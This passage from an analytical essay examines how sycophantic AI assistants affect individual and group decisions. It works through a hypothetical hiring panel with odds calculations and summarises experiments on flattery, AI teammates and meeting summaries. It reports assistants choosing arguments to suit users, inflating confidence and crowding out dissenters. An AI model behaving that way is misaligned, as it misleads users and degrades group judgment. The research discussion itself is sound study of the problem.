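Three other explanations for the narrowing fit the evidence poorly. Talking to the more sycophantic assistant had almost no net effect. It should have narrowed the gap further if flattery had annoyed people into changing their minds, and it should also have narrowed the gap if people had simply needed time to think. Nor was the narrowing any greater in tasks where people deliberated for longer. The chats don't seem to have merely added random error to people's choices either, since the ordinary assistant reduced errors by 0.12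 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer.

The best explanation seems to be that the assistant told people things they had not considered. In one task, participants decided how many tedious counting jobs to take for pay. When one participant leaned towards taking more, the ordinary assistant replied that this could increase their earnings but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than expected. The reply supported the participant's leaning but also gave a reason to reconsider it.

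### How the findings can fit together

Most of the disagreement between these studies shrinks once we consider what each assistant could tell its user that the user didn't already know. Someone who leans towards an option has usually thought of the main reasons for it, so the arguments against it are more likely to be new. Suppose an assistant gives a member who leans towards B six arguments for B and four for A, close to the proportion that Conlon and Schwardmann observed. If she had already thought of five of the six for B but only one of the four for A, she learns one new point for B and three for A, and if she is fair-minded, this reply would move her towards A even though it favours B.

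The same reasoning applied to hidden profiles, but it stops working when the assistant leaves out almost everything on the other side. In the number game, the confirming assistant's sequences always fitted the participant's guess, so none of them could correct it. The more sycophantic assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment fell between these cases, because about a quarter of its arguments opposed the user's leaning.

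The studies also used different comparisons, which answer different questions. Comparing an agreeing assistant with a disapproving one shows how far people's judgment depends on which reply they get. Comparing it with random examples shows what an ideal source of evidence could have achieved. Comparing it with a conversation about pets, or with no conversation, shows whether the advice left people better or worse off than no advice. Only two of the studies, one by Rathje and colleagues and one by Conlon and Schwardmann, provide much evidence on that last question, and in both the unmodified assistant did little harm or some good.

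The subjects people discussed may matter too. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had probably never seen their tasks before, and they had stated a leaning only minutes earlier, so it was easy to give up. People find it harder to reconsider their politics or their side of a quarrel, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's identity or self-regard is at stake. In a hiring decision, a member who has only skimmed the file has little attachment to B, but one who recruited B or has argued for B all month may find it harder to reconsider, as people do in a quarrel.

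An assistant can also change people's confidence separately from their choices. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary assistant made people more certain that their final choice was the best one for them, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others. The more sycophantic assistant raised certainty further but apparently improved accuracy less. Part of the concern about overconfidence therefore remains even in the study that found the most benefit. After consulting her assistant, a panel member could hold a more moderate view of B and still be less willing to revise it when a colleague brings new facts.

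The evidence is fairly consistent that an assistant's selection of facts and arguments changes people's minds more than its flattery does. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted the effect on choices, and flattery predicted it least. This fits Rathje and colleagues' experiment with and without facts, and Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone made no difference. A company that removed the compliments from its assistant but still let it choose arguments to suit the user would fix the less important problem.

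The studies found different effects from an ordinary assistant. In the number game, it left people more confident and mostly wrong, while in the 30 decisions it made them more confident and slightly more accurate. The task may explain the difference. When someone is estimating a tax bill, a language model can explain the calculation, and in most everyday choices it can suggest something the person overlooked. In the number game, people learned mainly from the sequences, and an assistant that chose sequences to fit their guess had little else to offer.

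The panel's case lies between the two. A member's assistant can point out strengths of A that she overlooked in the file and remind her that colleagues may know more than the file contains. But it cannot tell her how A rescued a project, which the fifth member remembers and which decides this case. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seem to have benefited from information their assistants already had, whereas the four assistants advising the members who favour B have no information about the rescue.

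### Whether people want more agreement

If users reward flattery, competition might make assistants worse over time. Cheng and colleagues found that when an assistant's replies endorsed people, they rated the replies as higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were 13% more willing to return to it. The researchers concluded that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones.

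Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant. On a five-point scale, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no clear upward trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024.

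In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was told to put accuracy first, one to agree gently and one to agree strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version about 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful than the others and about half a point less satisfying. They also trusted it half a point less than the unmodified version. But they rated the two versions told to agree no higher than the unmodified one, which already agreed with users a good deal.

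These results are consistent if approval rises as an assistant becomes less challenging, then levels off at around the amount of agreement that ordinary assistants already provide. Cheng and Rathje and their colleagues compared levels of agreement on either side of the rise, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared two levels on the plateau. Competition would then give developers little reason to make assistants either more or less sycophantic, which is a less worrying conclusion than Cheng and colleagues' but a more worrying one than Conlon and Schwardmann's.

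In Naveed and Fain's study, people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions with a chatbot, with no significant difference between its four versions. Average confidence also rose by similar amounts across the versions. However, people became less confident in 13.9% of their discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the unmodified one. The comparison is uncertain because each version had only about 50 users, and there was no group without a chatbot. Still, it suggests that an accuracy-first assistant could sometimes leave a member of the panel with enough doubt to ask her colleagues what they know.

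Staff may like such an assistant less if their employer provides one. It is unclear whether developers could prevent this, because Naveed and Fain's instructions changed both how much the assistant disagreed and how it sounded. A gentler tone could make the same corrections easier to accept if people disliked how the assistant sounded, but it would help less if they disliked being corrected.

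## When every member brings an agreeing assistant's view to the meeting

The experiments on individual users followed people only until they had made up their own minds. The panel's decision depends on how the four members who favour B respond the next morning, when the fifth describes how A rescued a project. A small shift in each person's confidence may decide whether her fact changes the outcome.

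### The panel in numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that the shared file favours B by 3 to 1, meaning that people would be three times as likely to see this evidence if B were the better candidate as if A were. Suppose also that the fifth member's memory favours A by 12 to 1. Someone who starts with no preference and reads only the file gives B a 75% chance of being the better candidate. Someone who also knows what the fifth member remembers gives A an 80% chance, because the combined evidence favours A by 12 to 3, or 4 to 1.

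Now suppose that members treat each assurance from an assistant as further evidence, worth 3 to 1 in favour of whichever candidate they were leaning towards. An assurance would deserve that weight if the assistant endorsed correct leanings three times as often as mistaken ones. After *k* assurances, a majority member who then hears the fifth member's fact has odds in favour of A of

12 ÷ (3 × 3^*k*).

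The fifth member's assistant has been supporting A, so her odds in favour of A are 4 × 3^*k*. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the assistant's advice counts 3 to 1 against the user's leaning.

| Advice each member received | Majority member before the meeting | Majority member after hearing the fact | Fifth member |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% for B | 80% for A | 80% for A |
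| One assurance | 90% for B | 57% for A | 92% for A |
| Two assurances | 96% for B | 69% for B | 97% for A |
| One reply against the leaning | 50% for each | 92% for A | 57% for A |

After one assurance, the four majority members still change their minds, but only just. After two, they stay with B, even though they have heard the fact, believed it and given it full weight. The second assurance could come from another evening with the assistant, or from a colleague who mentions at the start of the meeting that his assistant preferred B too.

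With no assurances, all five members would agree once they had heard everything. With two assurances, the fifth member is 97% sure of A and her colleagues are 69% sure of B, although they all know the same facts about the candidates. Discussing those facts further will not settle the disagreement, because the assurances caused it.

The assurances also mean that a new fact must be stronger to change a majority member's mind. Without them, the fact has to favour A by more than 3 to 1. After one assurance it has to favour A by more than 9 to 1, and after two, by more than 27 to 1. If majority members also discount the unwelcome fact to only 8 to 1, they still end up 73% confident in A without assistants, but 53% confident in B after a single assurance.

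The harm depends on members giving too much weight to the assistant's agreement. A member who realised that the assistant would have endorsed any leaning would ignore its assurance, and the first row would then apply.

It also depends on the direction of the advice. In the last row, the majority members arrive undecided and move to 92% for A when they hear the fact, while the fifth member drops to 57%. The one-assurance row has the same two percentages with the roles exchanged. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant pulled people away from their leanings, though far less strongly than this. A milder pull of 3 to 2 would put the majority members at 86% for A after they heard the fact and the fifth member at 73%. In their experiment, people's guesses about what others would choose also moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together. An ordinary assistant might therefore make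 members slightly less likely to assume that their colleagues think as they do.

If the advice does work this way, the main risk is that the fifth member stays silent. She may decide that a view she holds with 57% confidence isn't worth defending against four people, even though they would readily accept it if she spoke.

### What the assistants add to the conversation

Assistants can also affect which facts come up. Suppose again that each of the five members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, and that each member's assistant has read the same file and has its own 30% chance of getting any fact in it into the discussion through what its user says. The shared fact then has ten chances to come up instead of five, so the probability that someone mentions it rises from 83% to 97% (1 − 0.7^10). The probability for the private fact stays at 30% because no assistant has it.

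The ten chances are not really independent. Similar assistants will probably choose the same points from a file, so the facts they favour will come up almost every time and the ones they overlook will gain little from the extra chances.

An assistant could instead ask its user what she knows that her colleagues may not. If the question gives her a second, independent 30% chance of raising the private fact, the probability that the group hears it rises to 51% (1 − 0.7²). This is a large gain when one fact decides the matter, but it helps much less in a strict hidden profile where each of the five members holds a different essential fact, because the chance that all five facts come up rises only from 0.2% to 3.5%.

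Two experiments give some idea of how private assistants affect group discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three used a text chat to choose among three candidates for a faculty post. Each member knew four shared facts and two private ones about every candidate. In 46 of the groups, each member also had a private assistant that followed the chat. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or argue for another option when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The assistants did not know the facts about the candidates.

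All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of these groups, compared with 32.6% of the 46 groups without assistants. The groups with private assistants repeated shared facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much each group said and how many different facts it covered. But they mentioned only slightly more private facts about the best candidate, an average of 1.9 against 1.7, and that difference could easily be chance.

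So the assistants seem to have helped groups mainly to use the facts they heard. Córdova and colleagues suggest that an assistant may have repeated another member's unwelcome fact to someone who would otherwise have dismissed it. Some of the gain may also have come from easier agreement, because a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and unanimous votes of any kind were more common with assistants.

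These private assistants were designed to challenge premature agreement, and the researchers did not test an agreeable version. The result shows that private AI advice can help a group, but not whether flattering advice would. In the study's task, each member's facts also favoured a different candidate, whereas four of the five panel members start out on the same side.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss one of three disputed policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a neutral AI that asked them what they believed, what they actually knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without an AI, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

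An automated judge scored how well participants justified their views, respected counterarguments and looked for common ground. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the AI scored above the median group that had watched the video. Written reflection alone made no detectable difference. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the 88 groups without opposing views showed no measurable benefit.

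That is discouraging for a panel on which everyone leans towards B, including the member with the decisive fact. But everyone in these groups had read the same introduction, and the AI did not ask participants what they knew that others might not. The experiment shows that an assistant's questions can improve a discussion, but the rise from 30% to 51% is still only a calculation.

### Firmer leanings and contrary facts

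Assurances can do the damage in the table only if an agreeable assistant leaves people less ready to accept what a colleague tells them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*. They asked 83 people whether economic growth helps environmental protection. Each participant first discussed the question with a chatbot that either supported everything they argued, opposed everything or gave a point on each side. The participant then discussed it with a person secretly working for the researchers. This person used scripted arguments, disagreeing at first and gradually moving towards consensus.

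After the conversation, 59% of people who used the opposing chatbot had changed position (for, against or unsure), compared with 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with them and 31% of those who heard both sides from a balanced chatbot. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically reliable. Constant agreement did not fix opinions in place, since a third of the people who received it still changed position.

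The agreeable chatbot did not make people more combative with the human partner either. After using it, people expressed agreement in 49% of the relevant exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. They expressed disagreement in 12%, about as often as the other two groups. If the agreeable chatbot had made them stubborn, they should have agreed less with someone who contradicted them.

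Song and colleagues suggest that people copied the chatbot's agreeable manner. But agreeing phrases are weak evidence of an open mind, because a person can say "good point" and keep the same opinion. The conversation also ended only when the two agreed, so everyone had a reason to be accommodating. The statistical test treated 502 exchanges from only 83 people as separate observations, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

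Participants' comments about their human partners fit the worry better. When they praised their partner, those who had used the opposing chatbot mostly mentioned the quality of the person's reasoning, while those who had used the agreeable one more often mentioned friendliness. The comments come from only a few dozen people, but a panel member who thinks mainly about how pleasantly the fifth member spoke has not given much thought to the fact she shared.

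People may also harden their views without any assistant. In the experiment by Li, Qian and colleagues, participants who reflected in writing ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video. The questioning AI had no such effect, and 30% of its users adjusted their position before the discussion, compared with 23% after written reflection and 17% after the video. A member who prepares for the meeting alone may therefore become somewhat firmer too. An agreeable assistant is best compared with the preparation it replaces, which for some people will be rehearsing their own arguments.

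The evidence for this path is thus weaker than one might expect from the arithmetic. Song and colleagues' participants did not become visibly harder to talk to, but there was no correct answer to use in checking whether they had weighed their partner's arguments properly.

### Five assistants with one opinion

The panel's members may also mistake their assistants' agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose each member opens the meeting by reporting what their assistant said, and the panel counts each report as evidence worth 3 to 1. Four reports favour B and one favours A, a net of three for B, which gives odds of 27 to 1. The file raises the odds to 81 to 1. The fifth member's fact then lowers them to 81 to 12, so the panel would still give B an 87% chance of being the better candidate.

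If the fifth member counts the reports in the same way, she also reaches 87% for B and gives up her correct view, even though only she saw the decisive event. But the assistants may all be the same model reading the same file. In that case, their reports amount to one opinion at most, or to none if the model simply agreed with each user.

The assistants might also make members' arguments more alike. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026), 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. When people worked alone without AI, technical specialists proposed more technical solutions and commercial specialists proposed more commercial ones. This difference disappeared with AI.

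This was mostly good for the company. People working alone with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it, and their proposals were more balanced and less specialised without being worse. AI also seemed to help pairs combine their expertise. Pairs without it tended to produce either clearly technical or clearly commercial solutions, and the researchers thought this probably depended on which partner had more influence. Solutions from pairs with AI were spread more evenly across the range from technical to commercial.

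However, a group that exchanges such proposals could miss some of what its specialists know. When a technical specialist's proposal looks different from everyone else's, colleagues may ask what she knows. They have less reason to ask if an assistant has already filled her proposal with sensible commercial points. Disagreement led hidden-profile groups to go back over their facts, but a panel with five polished, similar briefings might think there is little to discuss. Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test this, because their lone workers never met as a group and each pair shared one AI tool.

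Participants in the experiment came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues mention sycophancy as one possible cause, since the tool may have made people more confident in their first ideas. They also suggest that people understand an idea less deeply when AI has helped to develop it. The ideas that AI users chose were still better on average, because they had better ones to choose from.

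A panel choosing between two existing candidates gets no such compensation, because its whole task is selection. But flattery and overconfidence alone don't explain the results, since AI users were 9 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their solution to rank in the top tenth, although their solutions were better.

Other work supports the idea that AI makes people's output more uniform. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Teams with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker, but their advertisements were more alike. People who delegated more work produced less varied advertisements, while teams that used their messages mainly to direct the task did not lose variety. The researchers did not assign these working styles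 at random, so other differences between the teams may explain part of the pattern.

The same distinction probably applies to preparing for a meeting, although writing an advertisement is different from arguing about a job candidate. A member who asks an assistant to write her assessment from the file will get much the same text as her colleagues, but if she first writes down her own experience of A and then asks for criticism, she will bring something that only she could supply.

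### Telling the assistant instead of a colleague

The day before the meeting, the fifth member might have asked another panel member whether the project with A was worth bringing up, and that colleague would have learned about it. If she asks an assistant instead, nobody else on the panel hears about it.

*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people turn to colleagues less when they work with AI. In the study, 248 knowledge workers read short scenarios about doing tasks with or without AI and made 2,444 judgments of how likely they would then be to seek colleagues' help. They said they would be less likely to seek help when the scenario involved AI, especially for brainstorming. The reduction was a greater problem for staff without management duties than for managers.

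Their explanation starts from the drawbacks of asking a colleague for help. A worker who asks admits that she can't solve the problem alone, takes up the colleague's time and may feel she owes something in return. Asking an assistant avoids these drawbacks. The same reasoning could apply to a half-formed objection, which is embarrassing to raise with a colleague if it turns out to be trivial. Trying it out on an agreeable assistant is especially comfortable.

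That finding may not apply to the panel, for several reasons. Participants reported their intentions in imagined situations, and people who ask for less help may still object when it matters. The researchers deliberately left the assistant's tone out of the scenarios, so the study did not test whether a flattering assistant keeps people away from colleagues more than a blunt one does. Chow and colleagues also cite research in which frequent AI use increased employees' need for company and led them to help colleagues more.

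Confiding in an assistant could even help if it prompts the panel member to speak, for example by replying that the rest of the panel needs to know about the rescued project. An agreeable assistant's reply probably depends on how she describes what she knows. If she writes that it is "probably nothing", an assistant that agrees will confirm that she can leave it out.

Making AI use visible may reduce the problem. In Chow et al.'s scenarios, people intended to seek more help from colleagues when they used AI in a workspace those colleagues could see. If a panel kept its members' questions to an assistant in a shared document, someone could at least notice that the fifth member had asked about A. But she might not ask an awkward question where everyone can read it.

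An employer could also collect what people tell an AI. *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance* (2026) describes a randomised study of about 2,000 consultants at a global strategy firm, which compares AI interviews about employees' concerns with ordinary surveys and with no organised way of raising concerns. The study's premise is that AI may gather scattered knowledge faster and more consistently than managers can. Unlike a private assistant, such a system passes what employees say to the firm, but employees know this and may be more careful about what they disclose.

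### A bolder dissenter

In the best case, an assistant's support leads the fifth member to speak. Having one ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, and an assistant might have a similar effect, although it won't be at the meeting to support her.

Making the fifth member more likely to speak could outweigh the harm from moderate assurance. Suppose members vote for whichever candidate they think is more likely to be better, and the fifth member has a 30% chance of mentioning her fact. Without assistants, the panel then chooses A 30% of the time. If one assurance doubles her chance of speaking, the panel chooses A 60% of the time, because colleagues who hear the fact are still 57% confident that A is better. After two assurances, the panel never chooses A, however likely she is to speak.

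The benefit disappears if she underrates her fact, for example by treating it as worth 2 to 1 for A instead of 12 to 1. After weighing it with the file, she is still 60% confident in B. An agreeable assistant then endorses B, and her confidence rises to 82%. She now has less reason to mention the fact than before she consulted the assistant, and nobody else on the panel knows she has it.

Song and colleagues' results offer little support for the idea that agreement makes people bolder. Their participants were no more likely to voice disagreement after talking to the agreeable chatbot than to the balanced one, and they agreed with their human partner somewhat more often. But each participant faced one polite stranger rather than a majority and had little to fear from disagreeing, so they needed little encouragement to speak up.

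The accommodating manner they observed may make a dissenter more persuasive, but a dissenter who has picked up the habit of agreeing may also give in sooner. The difference would show only in a group where the dissenter had something specific to defend.

Preparation may help the fifth member more than praise. In Li, Qian and colleagues' experiment, participants who had answered a neutral AI's questions said after their group discussions that they had felt slightly better prepared to discuss the policy than those who had reflected in writing. An assistant could similarly help her work out what she saw, how sure she is and why it bears on the job. She would then have reasons to give her colleagues that they could check, not just an assurance that she is right.

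### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how agreeable members' private assistants are and measured whether the group made the right choice. Any effect of agreeable assistants on group decisions, whether harmful or helpful, is therefore an inference. Researchers have studied agreeable advice to individuals, a single conversation after such advice, and groups whose private assistants were built to challenge them, but the results may not combine as the arithmetic assumes.

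The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is running a multi-stage experiment on how people respond to different levels of sycophancy and whether developers could adjust it for different users. Its researchers are interested in AI as an adviser on economically important decisions, whereas most earlier work treated it as a friend or confidant. The results should clarify how much weight people give to an assistant's assurance, for which the panel example used an invented number.

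A direct test would give groups a hidden-profile task and randomly assign their members to agreeable assistants, assistants with no special instructions, assistants that ask what only the user knows, or no assistant. Members would record their preference and confidence before and after the private conversation. The researchers would then need to record whether members mentioned the facts only they held, how much those facts changed the others' views, and what the group chose, because opposite effects on the dissenter and the majority could cancel out in the group's choice.

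The difficulty of the task would also matter. When all members start with the same wrong preference, so few groups succeed that agreeable assistants could hardly lower the success rate. A fairer test would include groups with one member who favours the right answer, since enough of these succeeded in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment that the rate could rise or fall.

Such a study would also have to be large. Córdova and colleagues could detect a rise from 33% to 57% with 46 groups in each condition. Researchers would need about 180 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 33% to 20%. With four conditions and groups of three, that would be some 2,100 people.

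## When an AI speaks in the meeting or summarises it

A shared assistant that agrees with anyone on the panel will probably agree with the four who favour B, since it hears from them most. An assistant that takes no side can still influence the panel through how much it talks, which facts it has and what it puts in the notes.

### Supportive and contrarian teammates

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 905 people in online groups of three, some of which secretly included one or two AI teammates. Each person did a task alone, discussed it by text for ten minutes and then did it alone again. The three tasks were ranking salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash landing in freezing wilderness, deciding how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and several pedestrians, and inventing a film plot.

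Supportive AI teammates encouraged people, affirmed what they said and steered the group towards consensus. Contrarian ones questioned assumptions and argued against whatever the group seemed to be settling on. All humans and AIs in the chat were named Kevin, Stuart or Bob. People could barely tell which teammates were AIs, correctly identifying an AI 31% of the time and mistaking a human for one 28% of the time.

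The table compares groups of two people and one AI with groups of three people. The differences are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Supportive AI | Contrarian AI |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | No reliable difference | −0.67 |
| Rated quality of the discussion | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| Individual improvement on the survival ranking | No reliable difference | +0.85 |

The survival ranking was the only task with an expert answer. The contrarian AI helped people most on that task, although raters judged its discussions to be worse and participants found them less safe. The supportive AI led to better-rated discussions but did not reliably improve accuracy. On the other two tasks, neither kind of teammate reliably changed how well individuals did.

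The raters, who did not know which groups contained an AI, scored how well members shared ideas, engaged with one another and moved towards a conclusion. These sound like signs of good deliberation, but the scores partly followed the tone of the conversation, since groups whose AI used fewer positive words received lower marks. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) sensibly recommends evaluating such tools by the quality of deliberation instead of by users' satisfaction, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest that even trained observers can mistake an agreeable discussion for an accurate one.

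The survival result is weak evidence that disagreement itself improved people's answers. Versions of the exercise have circulated since at least the 1980s, so the AI may have known the expert ranking. People who worked with two supportive AI teammates also improved 0.62 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and disagreement cannot explain that. No one in the experiment held a private fact, either. A contrarian AI might make the four panel members less confident in B, but the drop in psychological safety suggests it could also make the fifth member more reluctant to speak.

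Most participants also thought the objector was a person who meant what he said. An AI that everyone knows is playing devil's advocate may have less effect on people's answers and do less damage to the atmosphere.

### An AI that talks more than anyone else

An AI can crowd out a minority without arguing against it. *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues with 80 students in 33 teams of three. In 16 teams, the third member was an AI with the persona of a fellow student. Each team had about 18 minutes to decide whether to send rescuers up a mountain for a stranded climber. Halfway through, the teams learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings.

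The AI talked more than either student in all 16 teams, but its messages contained less new information than theirs. Students who worked with it also picked up less on their teammates' contributions, with an average score of 0.065, a third lower than the 0.098 in all-human teams. Each student also said less, and students felt that influence was less equally shared. The more of the conversation the AI took up, the less valued the students felt (correlation of −0.52, from only 16 teams). These differences appeared at the start of the discussion and did not grow.

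Teams with an AI had two students and the others had three, so some of the difference may come from the number of people. Pairs of students working without an AI would have made a useful comparison. The measure of new information also records whether a message adds to what the chat already contains, not whether it reveals a private fact.

Even so, an AI that talks a lot and has only the information everyone shares would make the sampling problem worse. Suppose an assistant has been given the panel's file and takes up so much of the meeting that each member's chance of mentioning any given fact falls from 30% to 20%, while the assistant has a 60% chance of mentioning each fact in the file. A shared fact then goes unmentioned only if all five members and the assistant leave it out, so it comes up with probability 1 − 0.8^5 × 0.4, or about 87%, compared with 83% before. The fifth member's private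 fact comes up 20% of the time instead of 30%. The meeting would sound well informed because the group would cover slightly more of the file than it would alone.

What the AI mentions can also influence what people talk about next. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports an experiment in which 20 teams of three or four people spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the hidden rules of a puzzle. At fixed intervals they heard a recorded message from an "AI" assistant. Teams talked more about whatever object the assistant had just mentioned than at other times, and they adopted some of its terms, even though they generally distrusted it and 77% of participants did not regard it as part of the team. When its hints were useless, teams still adopted its words for minor parts of the puzzle, but not for the central ones.

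The recordings were the same whatever the teams said, so the effect does not depend on the AI being clever or persuasive. Riedl and colleagues accept that a sheet of written instructions would probably have a similar influence. If an assistant opens the panel's discussion with three points from the file, the panel will therefore tend to discuss those three.

The influence can outlast the conversation with the AI. In a second experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from either an empathetic or a formal version of ChatGPT, then discussed the work face to face with an interviewer. Their remarks reused an average of 3.00 words from their own assistant's replies, compared with a chance baseline of 2.79 words shared with the other version's replies. The effect was real but small, at about one extra borrowed word in every five remarks.

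Most of these experiments observed each group only once, but *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams through five weekly sessions with an AI teammate limited to roughly 30% of the turns. In some teams, the AI asked "what if" questions when members agreed quickly. In the others, it invited quieter members to speak and acknowledged contributions the team had passed over, without proposing solutions or judging ideas.

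Students rated the second version less helpful in every session that the researchers analysed, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet their teams rated their own collaboration, including how well they addressed disagreements, lower than the other teams did at first and higher by the end. The invitations may have gradually worked. Nixon and colleagues also raise the possibility that the students bonded over an irritating teammate, and teams that found the AI less helpful did tend to improve more. Riedl and colleagues similarly found that teams with a useless, robotic-sounding assistant said "we" a great deal.

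Participants responded more warmly to the questioning AI than to Yan and colleagues' contrarian one. The questioning AI phrased its challenges as tentative questions, whereas the contrarian AI used more negative and moralising language than people did, so tone may explain much of the difference. But the students' weekly tasks did not measure whether either version led to better decisions.

### What the AI knows

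A talkative assistant would be easier to justify if it knew something the panel needed. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, tested this with 215 students in 81 teams, using a version of the task in which Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had asked groups to choose an airline pilot. There were three kinds of team:

| Team | What the AI knew | Accuracy |
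|---|---|---|
| Three people | No AI | – |
| Three people and an AI | Every fact that the three people held between them | Better than teams without an AI |
| Two people and an AI | The shared facts and the third member's private facts | No better than teams without an AI |

During a face-to-face discussion of up to 30 minutes, the team used a laptop to consult Alex, a chatbot built on ChatGPT. Members knew that each of them had some facts the others lacked, but they had to work out for themselves how much information Alex had.

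When Alex had all the facts, it could recommend the right candidate, whom hardly anyone would have favoured beforehand, and the team then had to discuss why. When it had only some of the facts, an honest assessment of them pointed to a wrong candidate, as it did for the human members. Zercher and colleagues expected that such an AI could confirm members' mistaken preferences. This would not be sycophancy, because the AI would reach the same conclusion without being told members' views.

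Trust made the problem worse. At least one person at the table already knew each fact that the fully informed Alex mentioned, and could confirm it. Nobody could confirm the partly informed Alex's private facts, and teams trusted it less, even though it was the one that could tell them something new. Groups are similarly wary of a colleague who mentions an unfamiliar fact, but they may also suspect that a chatbot has made it up. The teams with a partly informed AI were also smaller. The researchers adjusted for this, but it may still have affected the discussions.

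An assistant that has read only the hiring panel's file is in a weaker position than either version of Alex, because it has no private facts. If the panel asks for its opinion, it should honestly reply that B is slightly better. The panel would be wrong to treat this as a sixth opinion, because that would count the file twice. With the previous section's invented figures, double counting leaves the fifth member's colleagues 57% confident in A after she shares her fact, instead of 80%. One assurance from a flattering private assistant does the same amount of harm.

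The success of the fully informed Alex is encouraging for groups that can give an AI everything their members know. In the experiment, the researchers supplied that information. The panel's members would have to enter their own private facts, and the fifth member might leave out her fact for the same reasons she might not mention it in the meeting. If the others believe the assistant has everyone's information, they may then be less inclined to ask her.

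An AI can also ask for information it lacks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulated exercise in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its teammates had to choose a landing site for a pilot. Argon leaned towards a site called Bravo and asked whether anyone had new information or concerns. The ground liaison replied that the team seemed to have the information it needed. Argon then asked the liaison, who was likely to know, for any private notes about the runway or obstacles, and learned the decisive fact that floodwater had covered a third of Bravo's runway. Argon passed all six runs of the test. The later section on facilitators discusses whether employees answer a machine as frankly.

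### What the notes leave out

Suppose the fifth member does describe how A rescued the project. Her colleagues listen, then go back to discussing B's qualifications. An AI then summarises the hour-long discussion in half a page of notes.

Shortening a discussion tends to favour whatever people repeated. Suppose each mention of a fact has a 20% chance of reaching the notes, and each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, at most once. The fact that only the fifth member knows then has a 6% chance (0.3 × 0.2) of appearing in the notes, while a fact that all five know has a chance of 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%. The shared fact is more than four times as likely as the private one to appear in the notes, up from a little under three times as likely to come up in the discussion. The real imbalance may be larger, because groups also repeat shared facts more.

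None of this requires the AI to flatter anyone. A summariser that faithfully reports what the group mostly talked about will still leave out the lone objection. Someone who missed the meeting, or who has to approve its decision, then learns only what the notes contain. If the panel meets again, everyone will first read a file that includes those notes, which add to the case for B and omit her fact.

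The best measurements of this effect come from public consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had 18 language models summarise them. To look at minorities more closely, it then collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. A separate model, trained on people's ratings of summaries, scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

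The researchers identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented those who said yes less well than the others, with a gap of up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions with unusual content. On average, the summaries represented these less well, by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002. For comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by about 0.07.

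The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. Those who considered themselves a minority often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, writing, for example, that they were not sure and that more data was needed. Those with unusual opinions mostly did not realise this. One of them argued that tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The researchers think that the summaries missed the first group because its members were less confident or clear, and the second because models concentrate on dominant patterns. If the fifth member introduces a fact that nobody else has with "this may not matter, but", a summary could miss it for both reasons.

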